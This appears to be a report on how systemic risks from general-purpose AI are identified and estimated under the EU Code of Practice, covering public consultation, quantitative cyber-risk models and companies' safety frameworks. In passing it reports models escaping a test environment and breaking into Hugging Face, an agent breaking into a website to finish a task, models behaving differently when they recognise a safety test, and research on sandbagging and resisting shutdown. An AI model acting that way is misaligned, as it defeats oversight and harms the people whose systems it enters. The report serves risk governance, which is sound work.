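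This method is reasonable for counting common answers but can miss rare ones. If the 80 responses were a random selection, a harm that only three participants mentioned had about a 39% chance of appearing in none of them and therefore getting no category of its own. Those rare answers may be the most valuable for identifying risks. The researchers published all the responses, so a provider could still read them.

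The description of the technology also limited what people were likely to imagine. Respondents read that Tech-X 10 "can follow any instruction you give it" and answered questions about failure and misuse. Hardly any of them would have thought of an agent that breaks into a government website because its task is difficult. An organiser who wants to hear about loss of control has to describe a technology that might act in ways its users did not intend.

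### Letting people write the scenarios

Scenario writing gives participants more freedom. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked a diverse group of people to write scenarios about AI's future effects and derived from these a list of 50 types of impact on news and information, grouped into 10 themes. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used this list to test how many of these impacts GPT-4 would generate on its own. When the model was given only the general themes, trustworthiness was the only one for which it generated all the specific impacts.

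The comparison favours the human writers because their own answers set the standard. GPT-4 may also have described plausible impacts that were not on the list, and it is now an old model. Still, a provider that asked a model to stand in for the public would have missed harms that people had already described. The researchers then gave the model specific impacts and had it write scenarios about them, which seems a sensible division of labour.

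### From six compulsory risks to four

The drafting of the Code shows what happens when hundreds of organisations comment on a list of risks. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation received 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft 354 and a survey on the second 336. The compulsory list changed as follows:

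| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Treatment of other risks, such as privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add them. |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider them. |
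| Third draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text | The same four | Signatories must draw on them when compiling their first list. |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight rather than dropping it. Discrimination was removed from the compulsory list in March 2025. Sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent were never on that list, although the first draft included an open question about how to treat them.

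The first draft had already drawn similar complaints from very different organisations. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list neglected well-evidenced threats to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made much the same point in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2024). It expected most systemic harm to be unintentional and to come from immature products deployed at enormous scale. Its examples included a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and systems that summarise a person's history to decide on unemployment benefits.

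Hugging Face also suspected that the drafters had chosen risks the largest developers already discussed in their own safety frameworks. The second draft's selection criteria give this some support, because they favoured risks that a model provider could meaningfully assess and that existing work had shown how to assess. Such criteria tend to leave out harms that nobody has yet tried to measure, which are often the ones outsiders raise.

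But those criteria cannot explain the removal of discrimination. Bias is among the easiest risks to find tests for, and popular benchmarks contain tens of thousands of bias questions. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reasons. They thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to such risks, and they read the Act as covering only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

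CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. A product built on a risky model may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, and even if it does, the firm that built the product can do little about bias in the underlying model. On specificity, CDT cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is a counterexample to the idea that bias fades as models improve, though a finding about one dialect cannot settle the question for discrimination in general.

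Sixteen organisations and individuals signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission. They objected that the third draft turned risk assessment from "investigation and discovery" into a selection by the provider. They also objected that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had selected, so they would not correct an omission such as discrimination. This second objection is the strongest point in the letter, since it holds even if the drafters were right about the law.

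Others wanted a lighter Code or a shorter list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and asked for simplification. Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), proposed keeping cyber offence and moving the other three risks to the optional list. The company argued that small developers could not show that they had dealt properly with risks that lacked scientific consensus. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

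The compulsory list kept the same four risks, so none of these groups got the list it wanted. The rights groups did gain something in the final text, because signatories must now start from a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and abusive images. The examples also include public mental health and concentration of power, which were missing from the third draft's optional list as reproduced in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). A provider can still drop any of these examples after its own analysis.

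Later events showed that neither the experts nor the organisations they consulted could reliably tell which risks were remote. Grok produced intimate images without consent, at scale, on X, which was the kind of harm that the signatories of the open letter had wanted on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face itself. The break-in was not a complete loss of control, but it was much closer to one than to science fiction.

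### Who was in the room

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues believed that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Two of them belonged to the working groups, and the third had helped to write the AI Act. Pressure is plausible because the Code is voluntary and a large provider could refuse to sign it, while a rejected job applicant has no similar leverage. But the change in the list of risks does not prove it, because a drafter under no pressure could have reached the same four risks by reading "specific" narrowly.

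Access was also uneven. The European Commission's web page *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* announced dedicated workshops for model providers and the chairs' plan to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional ones. One workshop for civil society took place on 24 March 2025, six days before comments on the draft closed.

The time for comments was short from the beginning. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and comments were due on 28 November. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited respondents to rate their agreement with individual measures and sub-measures and to answer open questions on them. A digital rights group with a staff lawyer could do this in two weeks, but a carer who relies on a chatbot for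 medical advice probably could not, and would be unlikely to know about the survey.

The consultation was therefore much better at collecting the positions of organisations than the experiences of individuals. Organisations can speak for people who have no time to take part, and they remember what happened to earlier laws, but they also have their own causes. Finding out what worries ordinary users would still have required a study like Particip-AI.

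### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Large online platforms have had to assess systemic risks under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2023. Hacker and colleagues list the four categories these assessments must cover: illegal content, fundamental rights, public debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. A large social network must therefore assess the risk of discrimination, while the provider of a general-purpose model may be able to argue that it doesn't have to.

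The Digital Services Act also goes further than the Code on consultation. Its recitals recommend that platforms involve representatives of users and affected groups where appropriate, and the Act requires them to publish information about any consultations behind their assessments. The Code requires a provider to report to the AI Office whether outside input informed its decision to proceed with a model, but the public may see only a summary of that report.

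A broader list has not guaranteed a good search. CDT cites an early analysis of the first published assessments, which found that platforms had concentrated on what users post and neglected risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms. A company assessing itself has an obvious reason to look at its users first. Users might have corrected this. For example, a teenager can describe how watching one video about dieting led to an evening of similar videos. That account is evidence about the algorithm rather than the people who made the videos.

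AI providers are also tempted to look for criminals among their customers rather than faults in their own training methods, because it is more comfortable. Publishing a list of consultations does not remove this temptation, since a platform can consult many organisations without changing anything.

Hacker and colleagues report another criticism of the Digital Services Act, that it never defines systemic risk. This allows the Act to cover new harms, but it also leaves room for political pressure and bargaining by the platforms. Deciding how to respond to a threat to public debate, for example, involves choices about values, so regulators, companies, experts and civil society will compete to make them. Consultation can bring in people who would otherwise have no part in these choices, though it does not end the competition.

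### Four objections

Participants rarely resemble the population. Those in Particip-AI had all signed up to a website for paid studies, and the researchers deliberately recruited similar numbers from groups of very different sizes. This helps to find harms because it brings in more people from small groups, but an analyst has to correct for it when ranking harms. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a sample but 7% of the population, and 60% of its members fear a certain harm, compared with 30% of everyone else. The share of people who fear the harm is 36% in the sample and about 32% after correction. This correction cannot supply the views of people who are never online.

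Consultation can also be just for show, since a company may ask people what they fear and then release the model as planned. Leslie and colleagues make this harder by including a step for returning to earlier work and reporting on it. A provider could go further and record, for every harm that participants raised, whether it added that harm to its list and why. The AI Office could then ask to see this record along with the provider's other key decisions. The provider could still disagree with participants, but it would have to write down its reasons.

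There are many technical risks that most people cannot foresee, such as a model recognising a safety test and behaving differently in it. The design of *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) suggests a way round this. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of scenario. Some read only about a use of AI and said what could go wrong, how likely it was and what might follow. Others read about the same sort of use with a failure already described, then judged its likelihood and named a consequence.

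People who are bad at predicting failures may still be good at tracing their consequences. A nurse is unlikely to predict that an AI agent will lock a hospital's database while trying to finish a task. But if she is told that it has happened, she can explain what a security specialist could not: which patients would be in danger after an hour, what staff would write on paper and which mistakes they would make when copying it back. Specialists can therefore describe the failure in a risk scenario, and the people who live with the results can describe what happens next. However, this means the nurse is never asked about a failure that the specialists overlook.

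Some details are too dangerous to share with the public, such as whether a particular method of growing a virus would work, or an unrepaired flaw in banking software. Most public input doesn't require them. Without learning how an attack works, people can say how much disruption they would accept, whom an evacuation plan would leave behind or whether a safeguard would stop them getting legitimate help. Red-teaming is more difficult, because a participant may discover something hazardous by accident. Organisers can reserve the most dangerous subjects for vetted specialists and have everyone else report their findings privately, so that the provider can fix any problems before they are published.

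## How are the different kinds of evidence combined?

A provider can use different kinds of evidence to inform the same risk scenario, even if they are too different to average. For example, it may have a nurse's account of what happens when a hospital database locks, a news report about an agent that broke into a website, a score from a cyber range and a panel's guess at how many criminals would try an attack. Outside information shows how often earlier attacks or accidents happened and what steps they involved. Capability tests show which of those steps a model makes easier. Experts estimate what the other sources leave out, and people who would suffer the harm can describe how bad it would be.

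### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals try to shut down regional water companies and demand a ransom. They make 20 attempts a year. In each attempt they must get into the company's office network (a chance of 0.5), move from there to the machines that control the pumps (0.2) and keep the engineers from restoring the supply for several days (0.1). Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have worked. A successful attack causes €50 million of damage, so the expected loss per year is

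20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × €50 million = €10 million

These figures come from incident records and case studies. The provider's new model then does well on a cyber range, and experts judge from the results that it would raise the first two chances to 0.8 and 0.4:

20 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × €50 million = €32 million

The model therefore adds €22 million a year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 18% to 48%.

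The chance of delaying the engineers is the least supported estimate here, because no test covers it. If it is really 0.05, the expected loss with the model is €16 million, and if it is 0.3, the loss is €96 million. In both cases the loss is 3.2 times what it would be without the model, provided the model doesn't help with this step. If the model raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss is almost ten times what it would be without the model. The provider should therefore test next whether its model can sabotage a recovery.

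Some decisions can be made before that test. A filter that blocked the model's help with reaching the pumps would cut the loss from €32 million to €16 million, while one that blocked its help with entering the office network would cut it only to €20 million. The first filter is better whatever the chance of delaying the engineers, because both results are multiplied by that chance.

### SaferAI's six steps

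SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a full method for such calculations in December 2025. Murray and colleagues divide it into six steps, which their companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies to cyber offence:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack. Its lists for cyber offence give 560 combinations, of which it kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It favoured attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.
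2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The team includes a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack.
3. Estimate the risk without AI. The team uses past frequencies, case studies and data from police and security companies, and a specialist reviews the result.
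4. Choose indicators. Each parameter that AI could change gets a benchmark with relevant tasks. The team used Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Uplift studies and red-teaming give fuller evidence, but a benchmark is much cheaper to repeat on the next model.
5. Estimate the effect of AI at several capability levels. As in the malware workshop, experts follow the IDEA protocol and suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest a model can solve. They do this for about five tasks per parameter and give a range each time.
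6. Carry the uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation, and produces a spread of possible annual losses.

The fifth step makes the method reusable. In the water example, experts might estimate the expected loss at five levels of capability as €11 million, €15 million, €21 million, €32 million and €54 million. When a new model comes out, the provider can run the benchmark and look up the matching estimate without assembling another panel of experts.

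Drawing all the values from one expert at a time can change the answer a great deal. Suppose one expert thinks the model makes no difference, which gives a loss of €10 million. Another thinks it would triple the attempts to 60 and raise the three chances to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives €288 million. The average of their results is €149 million. If the computer mixed their answers freely, the average would be only €78 million, because most of the mixtures would combine low values from one expert with high values from the other.

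### What the method found

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single parameter explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimates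 of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be serious underestimates.

In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts partly justified this by arguing that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers. But the report also found that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average. The method calculates the average of a quantity such as damage as

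average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage from an attack on a water company is most likely €30 million but could be anything from €10 million to €170 million, the average is €50 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might still give a narrower range, €20 million to €40 million, with the same most likely value. The average then falls to €30 million and the expected loss falls from €10 million to €6 million, although nothing about the attacks has changed.

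The report advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and recommends using them only to make comparisons and to see the direction of effects. Even some comparisons between scenarios look doubtful because of the problem with the ranges. The calculations are also old for this field. When they were made, the best systems had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The report also estimated the risk from a model that could solve all of them. That estimate was significantly higher and is probably a better guide to current models. The experts would need harder tasks to estimate the risk from a model that can do still more.

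### The baseline and the release

Every estimate of added harm depends on how much harm there was before. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. For cybercrime without AI, they start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, because its figure covers only cases reported to it. A model that made cybercrime 1% worse would add $5 billion a year on the first figure and $166 million on the second. Anterola and colleagues prefer the larger figure but treat it as a rough guide, partly because it includes spending on defence.

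They also multiply the added harm by a factor for how the provider releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less than 1, and a downloadable model can count as more than 1, since anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards. In the water example, a factor of 0.2 for vetted access would reduce the added harm from €22 million to €4.4 million. This is a convenient way to include affordances in the calculation, but the evidence for the factors is the weakest part of the model, as they acknowledge, and a provider that wants to release a model could easily choose a low one.

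### When the evidence disagrees

Experts may believe that a model can do something it failed to do in a test. An assessor can weigh such conflicting evidence using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can be updated as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks for combining varied evidence about models, attackers and defences.

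Suppose experts think there is a 60% chance that a model can reach the pumps' controls, and the model then fails the test. If the evaluators did a poor job of elicitation, so that a capable model would have failed 40% of the time, the probability falls only to about 38%:

0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.38

If a capable model would have failed only 5% of the time, the probability falls to 7%. Doubts about elicitation also affect every scenario that relies on the test. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of a test missing a model's ability would be the largest source of uncertainty in a risk model that included it explicitly.

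Large networks are hard to build. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods in response to an attack and attackers then adapting.

Conflicts are harder to resolve when experts fear a risk that no test measures, such as the concentration of power. The provider should not treat a missing test as a score of zero. It can ask the experts to explain how the harm could come about and then look for a part of that explanation it can measure, such as how many hospitals depend on one provider and how long they would need to switch to another. If the experts cannot explain how the harm could come about, the provider has less reason to give the risk priority, though under the Code's precautionary principle it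 should not treat poor data as evidence of safety.

Sometimes a test reveals an ability that nobody has connected with harm. Risk analysts then need an event tree, which starts from an event and follows its possible consequences, rather than the fault tree they usually build, which starts from a harm and works back to its causes. Suppose open-ended testing shows that a model can work out where someone took a photograph from the shape of a window frame and a patch of sky. Analysts could ask who would want this ability, and would soon think of a violent man looking for his former partner, or a government looking for exiled critics. They could then ask whether the harm could spread widely enough to be systemic. If they find no serious path to systemic harm, the ability can stay off the list of risks, but the provider should record it in case a later incident suggests such a path.

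Users may also report harm from a model that passed its tests. Often both the report and the test results are correct. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 conversations without a mistake. If it has ten million conversations a day, it would give such advice about 1,000 times a day. A confirmed report proves that the harm can happen, even if the model passed its tests. The provider should try to reproduce the failure with the same version, tools and settings, and then add that situation to the test. If it can't reproduce the failure, it should check whether the product around the model caused it before dismissing the report.

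### Six risks compared

The evidence is very uneven, even among the four specified risks:

| Risk | Outside information | Tests | Expert and public judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Very few attacks to learn from | Question sets and trials with beginners, but no test of a whole attack | High concern, but few people know both AI and the relevant science |
| Cyber offence | Crime statistics and break-ins by AI agents | Simulated networks and real software flaws | Panels have estimated individual steps of an attack. |
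| Loss of control | Cases that companies find in their own logs and disclose | Alignment tests, which models often suspect are tests | Sharp disagreement about how plausible it is |
| Harmful manipulation | Research on persuasion, and public traces of campaigns | At an early stage, sometimes with one model persuading another | Experts worry about false information. Users may not notice manipulation. |
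| Discrimination | Studies of bias in models | Tens of thousands of questions, mostly far from real decisions | Rejected applicants can describe the harm but rarely see its cause. |
| Power concentration | Market shares, contracts and ownership | None on the model itself | Among the five most severe risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues |

Cyber offence has the best evidence overall, so it is the natural place to try numerical methods. But the quality of evidence is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of model to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. Thin evidence is a reason for better studies and wider safety margins, not for treating biological weapons as a smaller risk than ransomware.

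Murray and colleagues' method suits harms with a recognisable sequence of steps, and they do not claim that it works for bias or effects on the labour market. For power concentration, a provider can collect facts about the market but cannot express the result as a number of attempts multiplied by a chance of success, because competition or trust is lost gradually, with no single moment of success or failure.

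### What the Code requires

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a provider's risk model must build on its scenarios and take into account the outside information and the test results. The estimate of probability and severity must also consider serious incidents.

The Code leaves the form of the estimate open. A provider may call a risk "moderate", place it in a matrix as unlikely but high-impact, or give ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros. The provider must use at least state-of-the-art methods, but the Code does not name any. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk.

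The Code also does not tell providers how to weigh a reassuring test result against a panel's concerns, or what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable. Providers must decide for themselves and justify their decisions to the AI Office. In its report on a model, a provider must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe its assumptions about how people will use the model, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The last requirement is especially useful when evidence conflicts. For example, a provider that relied on a test the model failed could write that its conclusion depends on the model being unable to reach industrial controls. If someone later showed that the model could reach them, the provider would have to update its report.

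Providers must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. They can't find the overall risk just by adding up the scenarios, because scenarios can overlap. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios concerns criminals who steal logins and sell them, and part of the damage it counts comes from ransomware attacks by the buyers. An assessor who added that scenario to the ransomware ones could count some attacks twice.

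### Objections to numbers

A figure such as €32 million looks more certain than it is. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed risk models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Adding detail also adds possible relationships between parameters, which modellers have to estimate or ignore. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

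The numbers are also hard to check. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can draw on decades of records about parts and accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Assessors can still check individual steps. If a risk model implies that AI doubles a beginner's chance of moving through a network, an uplift study can test that claim. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies take place, which would prevent them from adjusting their estimates afterwards.

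Averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose 98 of 100 successful attacks on water companies cost €10 million each and the other two cost €2 billion each. The average is about €50 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate €10 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

If nobody has ever attempted a type of attack, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero, so experts have to estimate the number of attempts directly, with no history to guide them. Because risk models cover only the scenarios that someone chose, their total is often closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Jackson and colleagues consider such minimums useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to showing that a model is safe.

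These are good reasons not to release a model on the strength of one number, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because a verbal estimate can rest on the same guesses and make them harder to see. If a provider predicts that a model will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays the same, everyone can see that the estimate was wrong. A provider that predicted a "significant" increase could claim to have been right after almost any outcome. Numbers also help experts find exactly where they disagree, which in the water example might be only the third step.

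### Scores, matrices and tiers

Qualitative scores are quick and suit risks for which any number would be invented, but two assessors may mean different things by "moderate". A matrix is more precise because it separates probability from severity, but it can still rank risks wrongly. Suppose a matrix divides probabilities into 1–10% and 10–100%, and has a single band for damage between €10 million and €100 million. A risk with a 9% chance of €90 million in damage has an expected loss of €8.1 million. A risk with an 11% chance of €11 million in damage has an expected loss of €1.2 million, but the matrix ranks it higher because its probability falls in the upper band.

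Another option is to build several risk models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Many of the workshop's participants expected the field to need more than one model. Two models might produce annual damage estimates of €5 million and €80 million, but the same safeguard might help most in both. That shared result is more useful for choosing a safeguard than either estimate. If the best safeguard also differs between the models, comparing their assumptions should show what to investigate.

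The Code's risk tiers are based mainly on capability, which evaluators can check more easily than an estimate of harm. But someone still has to decide where each tier begins. Companies also define their tiers differently. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI defines its cyber tiers by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its tier by additional expected harm, so the same model can reach one company's tier without reaching the other's.

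A risk model can connect the two kinds of tier. Suppose the provider in the water example decides that its model may add at most €20 million to the expected annual loss. At the five capability levels, the added losses are €1 million, €5 million, €11 million, €22 million and €44 million, so the tier should begin at the fourth level.

The uncertain third step shows why the Code also requires a safety margin. If the chance of delaying the engineers is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the added loss at every level triples, and the third level already adds €33 million. A provider that acts when its model reaches the third level would be protected against this error. It might have to act at the second level to protect against poor elicitation or a failed safeguard as well.

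## What do companies and regulators do in practice?

A safety margin helps only with risks that a provider has already identified. The largest developers publish frameworks that explain what they look for, when they add safeguards and who decides. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two, one written to comply with the law and one that sets out the company's own policy.

### The risks on the companies' lists

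OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It is both the company's public summary for the Code and the framework that California's law requires. It lists only the Code's four specified risks.

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since a campaign depends on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests don't include, but the Code still requires risk tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's CBRN safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

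Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has four domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for misalignment and the automation of machine-learning research. Anthropic (2026) says its compliance framework covers the Code's four risks and adds sabotage by AI systems to loss of control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different list of risks. It has no threshold for cyber offence but has one for models that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, partly because rapid progress there could upset the global balance of power. This is the closest any of these companies comes to listing concentration of power, which the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put among the five most severe risks. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

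None of the three companies lists discrimination. Anthropic says it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately, and Google refers to other company practices for risks outside its framework. So the companies do some work on these harms, but without the risk scenarios and acceptance criteria that the Code requires for a systemic risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company considered classifying discrimination as a systemic risk under the Code and decided against it, because companies send the fuller documents only to the AI Office.

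### How a new risk gets onto a list

The clearest entry rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
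- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, or that cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Biased hiring software would probably fail at least two of these criteria, because employers discriminated long before 2021 and the harm builds up over months. Since the harm is lost jobs rather than deaths, it would count as severe only if the economic damage were enormous. Concentration of power might be severe enough, but it would fail the measurability criterion because nobody has a test for it.

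The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI partially addresses this with its "Research Categories", a second list for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the framework's criteria. They include sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The list lets OpenAI keep track of a risk while researchers work out how to measure it, but it does not cover risks that nobody has named.

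The fixed date in the "net new" criterion is a good idea, because if OpenAI compared each new model with its rivals' latest ones, every company could call a danger old as soon as one of them had created it. At a later stage, when Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it does consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

To set its thresholds, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. In September 2025 it announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which built on its research into how AI manipulates people (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for CBRN and for misalignment and automated research, meant to catch less extreme risks earlier.

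OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Two leading developers therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same risk within five months. OpenAI added manipulation back in May 2026, in the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations. It probably would not have done so as soon without the Code's compulsory list.

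### Whom the companies consult

The companies mostly consult specialists and governments. OpenAI mentions academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. It says it "may" seek input from other stakeholders but does not commit to doing so. Google relies on its own expertise and outside research, and involves external experts as needed. Anthropic says that the UK's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR have tested its models. Anthropic also works with civil society on child safety and elections.

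The three companies describe users mainly as people who report problems. OpenAI counts user feedback among the ways to detect a safety incident, and Anthropic gives users an email address for safety issues. These channels can reveal a harm after it has occurred. None of the companies describes asking people such as rejected job applicants which risks belong on the list.

Meta is a useful comparison because it publishes more of its reasoning about how harm could happen. Its entry below and the scores that follow come from SaferAI's study of the companies' 2025 frameworks.

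| Company | Risks listed | How a risk qualifies | Outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Code's four. Its own policy adds AI self-improvement. | Five published criteria | Academics, experts, industry bodies, governments |
| Anthropic | The Code's four. Its own policy adds automated research. | Its own policy covers threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. | Experts, outside testers, some civil society groups |
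| Google | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and misalignment with automated research | A foreseeable path to significant or severe harm | External experts and governments, where appropriate |
| Meta | "Catastrophic outcomes", such as an automated attack on a well-defended company | Criteria like OpenAI's, with written threat scenarios | External experts, where relevant |

### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0% on a criterion, for not mentioning it, to 100%. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

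Risk identification made up a quarter of the total. It covered the classification of known risks, the search for unknown ones and the working out of risk scenarios:

| Company | Score for risk identification |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% |
| xAI | 22% |
| G42 | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 14% |
| Magic | 12% |
| Amazon | 11% |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Naver | 7% each |

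The median company scored 16%. Had it adopted the best provision any company had for each criterion, it would have scored 47%, almost three times as much. Meta, for example, publishes concrete scenarios, including one in which an AI system takes over a fully patched corporate network without human help.

Copying one another's practices would barely help companies find unknown risks, because no company scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal some, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". But none of the 12 companies sets out to discover unidentified kinds of risk or commits to using its red teams' findings to improve its risk models.

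The companies also did poorly at justifying why they left out certain risks, with only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scoring above 10%. Cohere did explain that it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because research on them lacked mature methods. But a company that waits for better research before listing a risk has little reason to fund that research.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it described in a 2022 paper, because they counted only frameworks. Companies may therefore be looking for unknown risks despite their near-zero scores in this area, but they could stop without breaking a promise.

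Companies also get credit for having a rule, regardless of its quality, so a company can do well with a threshold set far too high to catch anything. SaferAI derived the criteria from its own model of good practice, and it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores. Rankings depend heavily on the choice of criteria and scoring method. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. The finding that no company had written down a search for unknown risks is more dependable than the ranking.

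Several frameworks have changed since then, but the gap on unknown risks remains. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic issued five newer versions between February and July 2026. The first dropped the company's commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not pause. It also introduced regular risk reports with outside review, which is why METR examined one. Google now says that it continues to assess whether other kinds of severe risk could arise, which might add a few points to its SaferAI score, but it does not explain how it does this. OpenAI's governance framework refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks without describing them.

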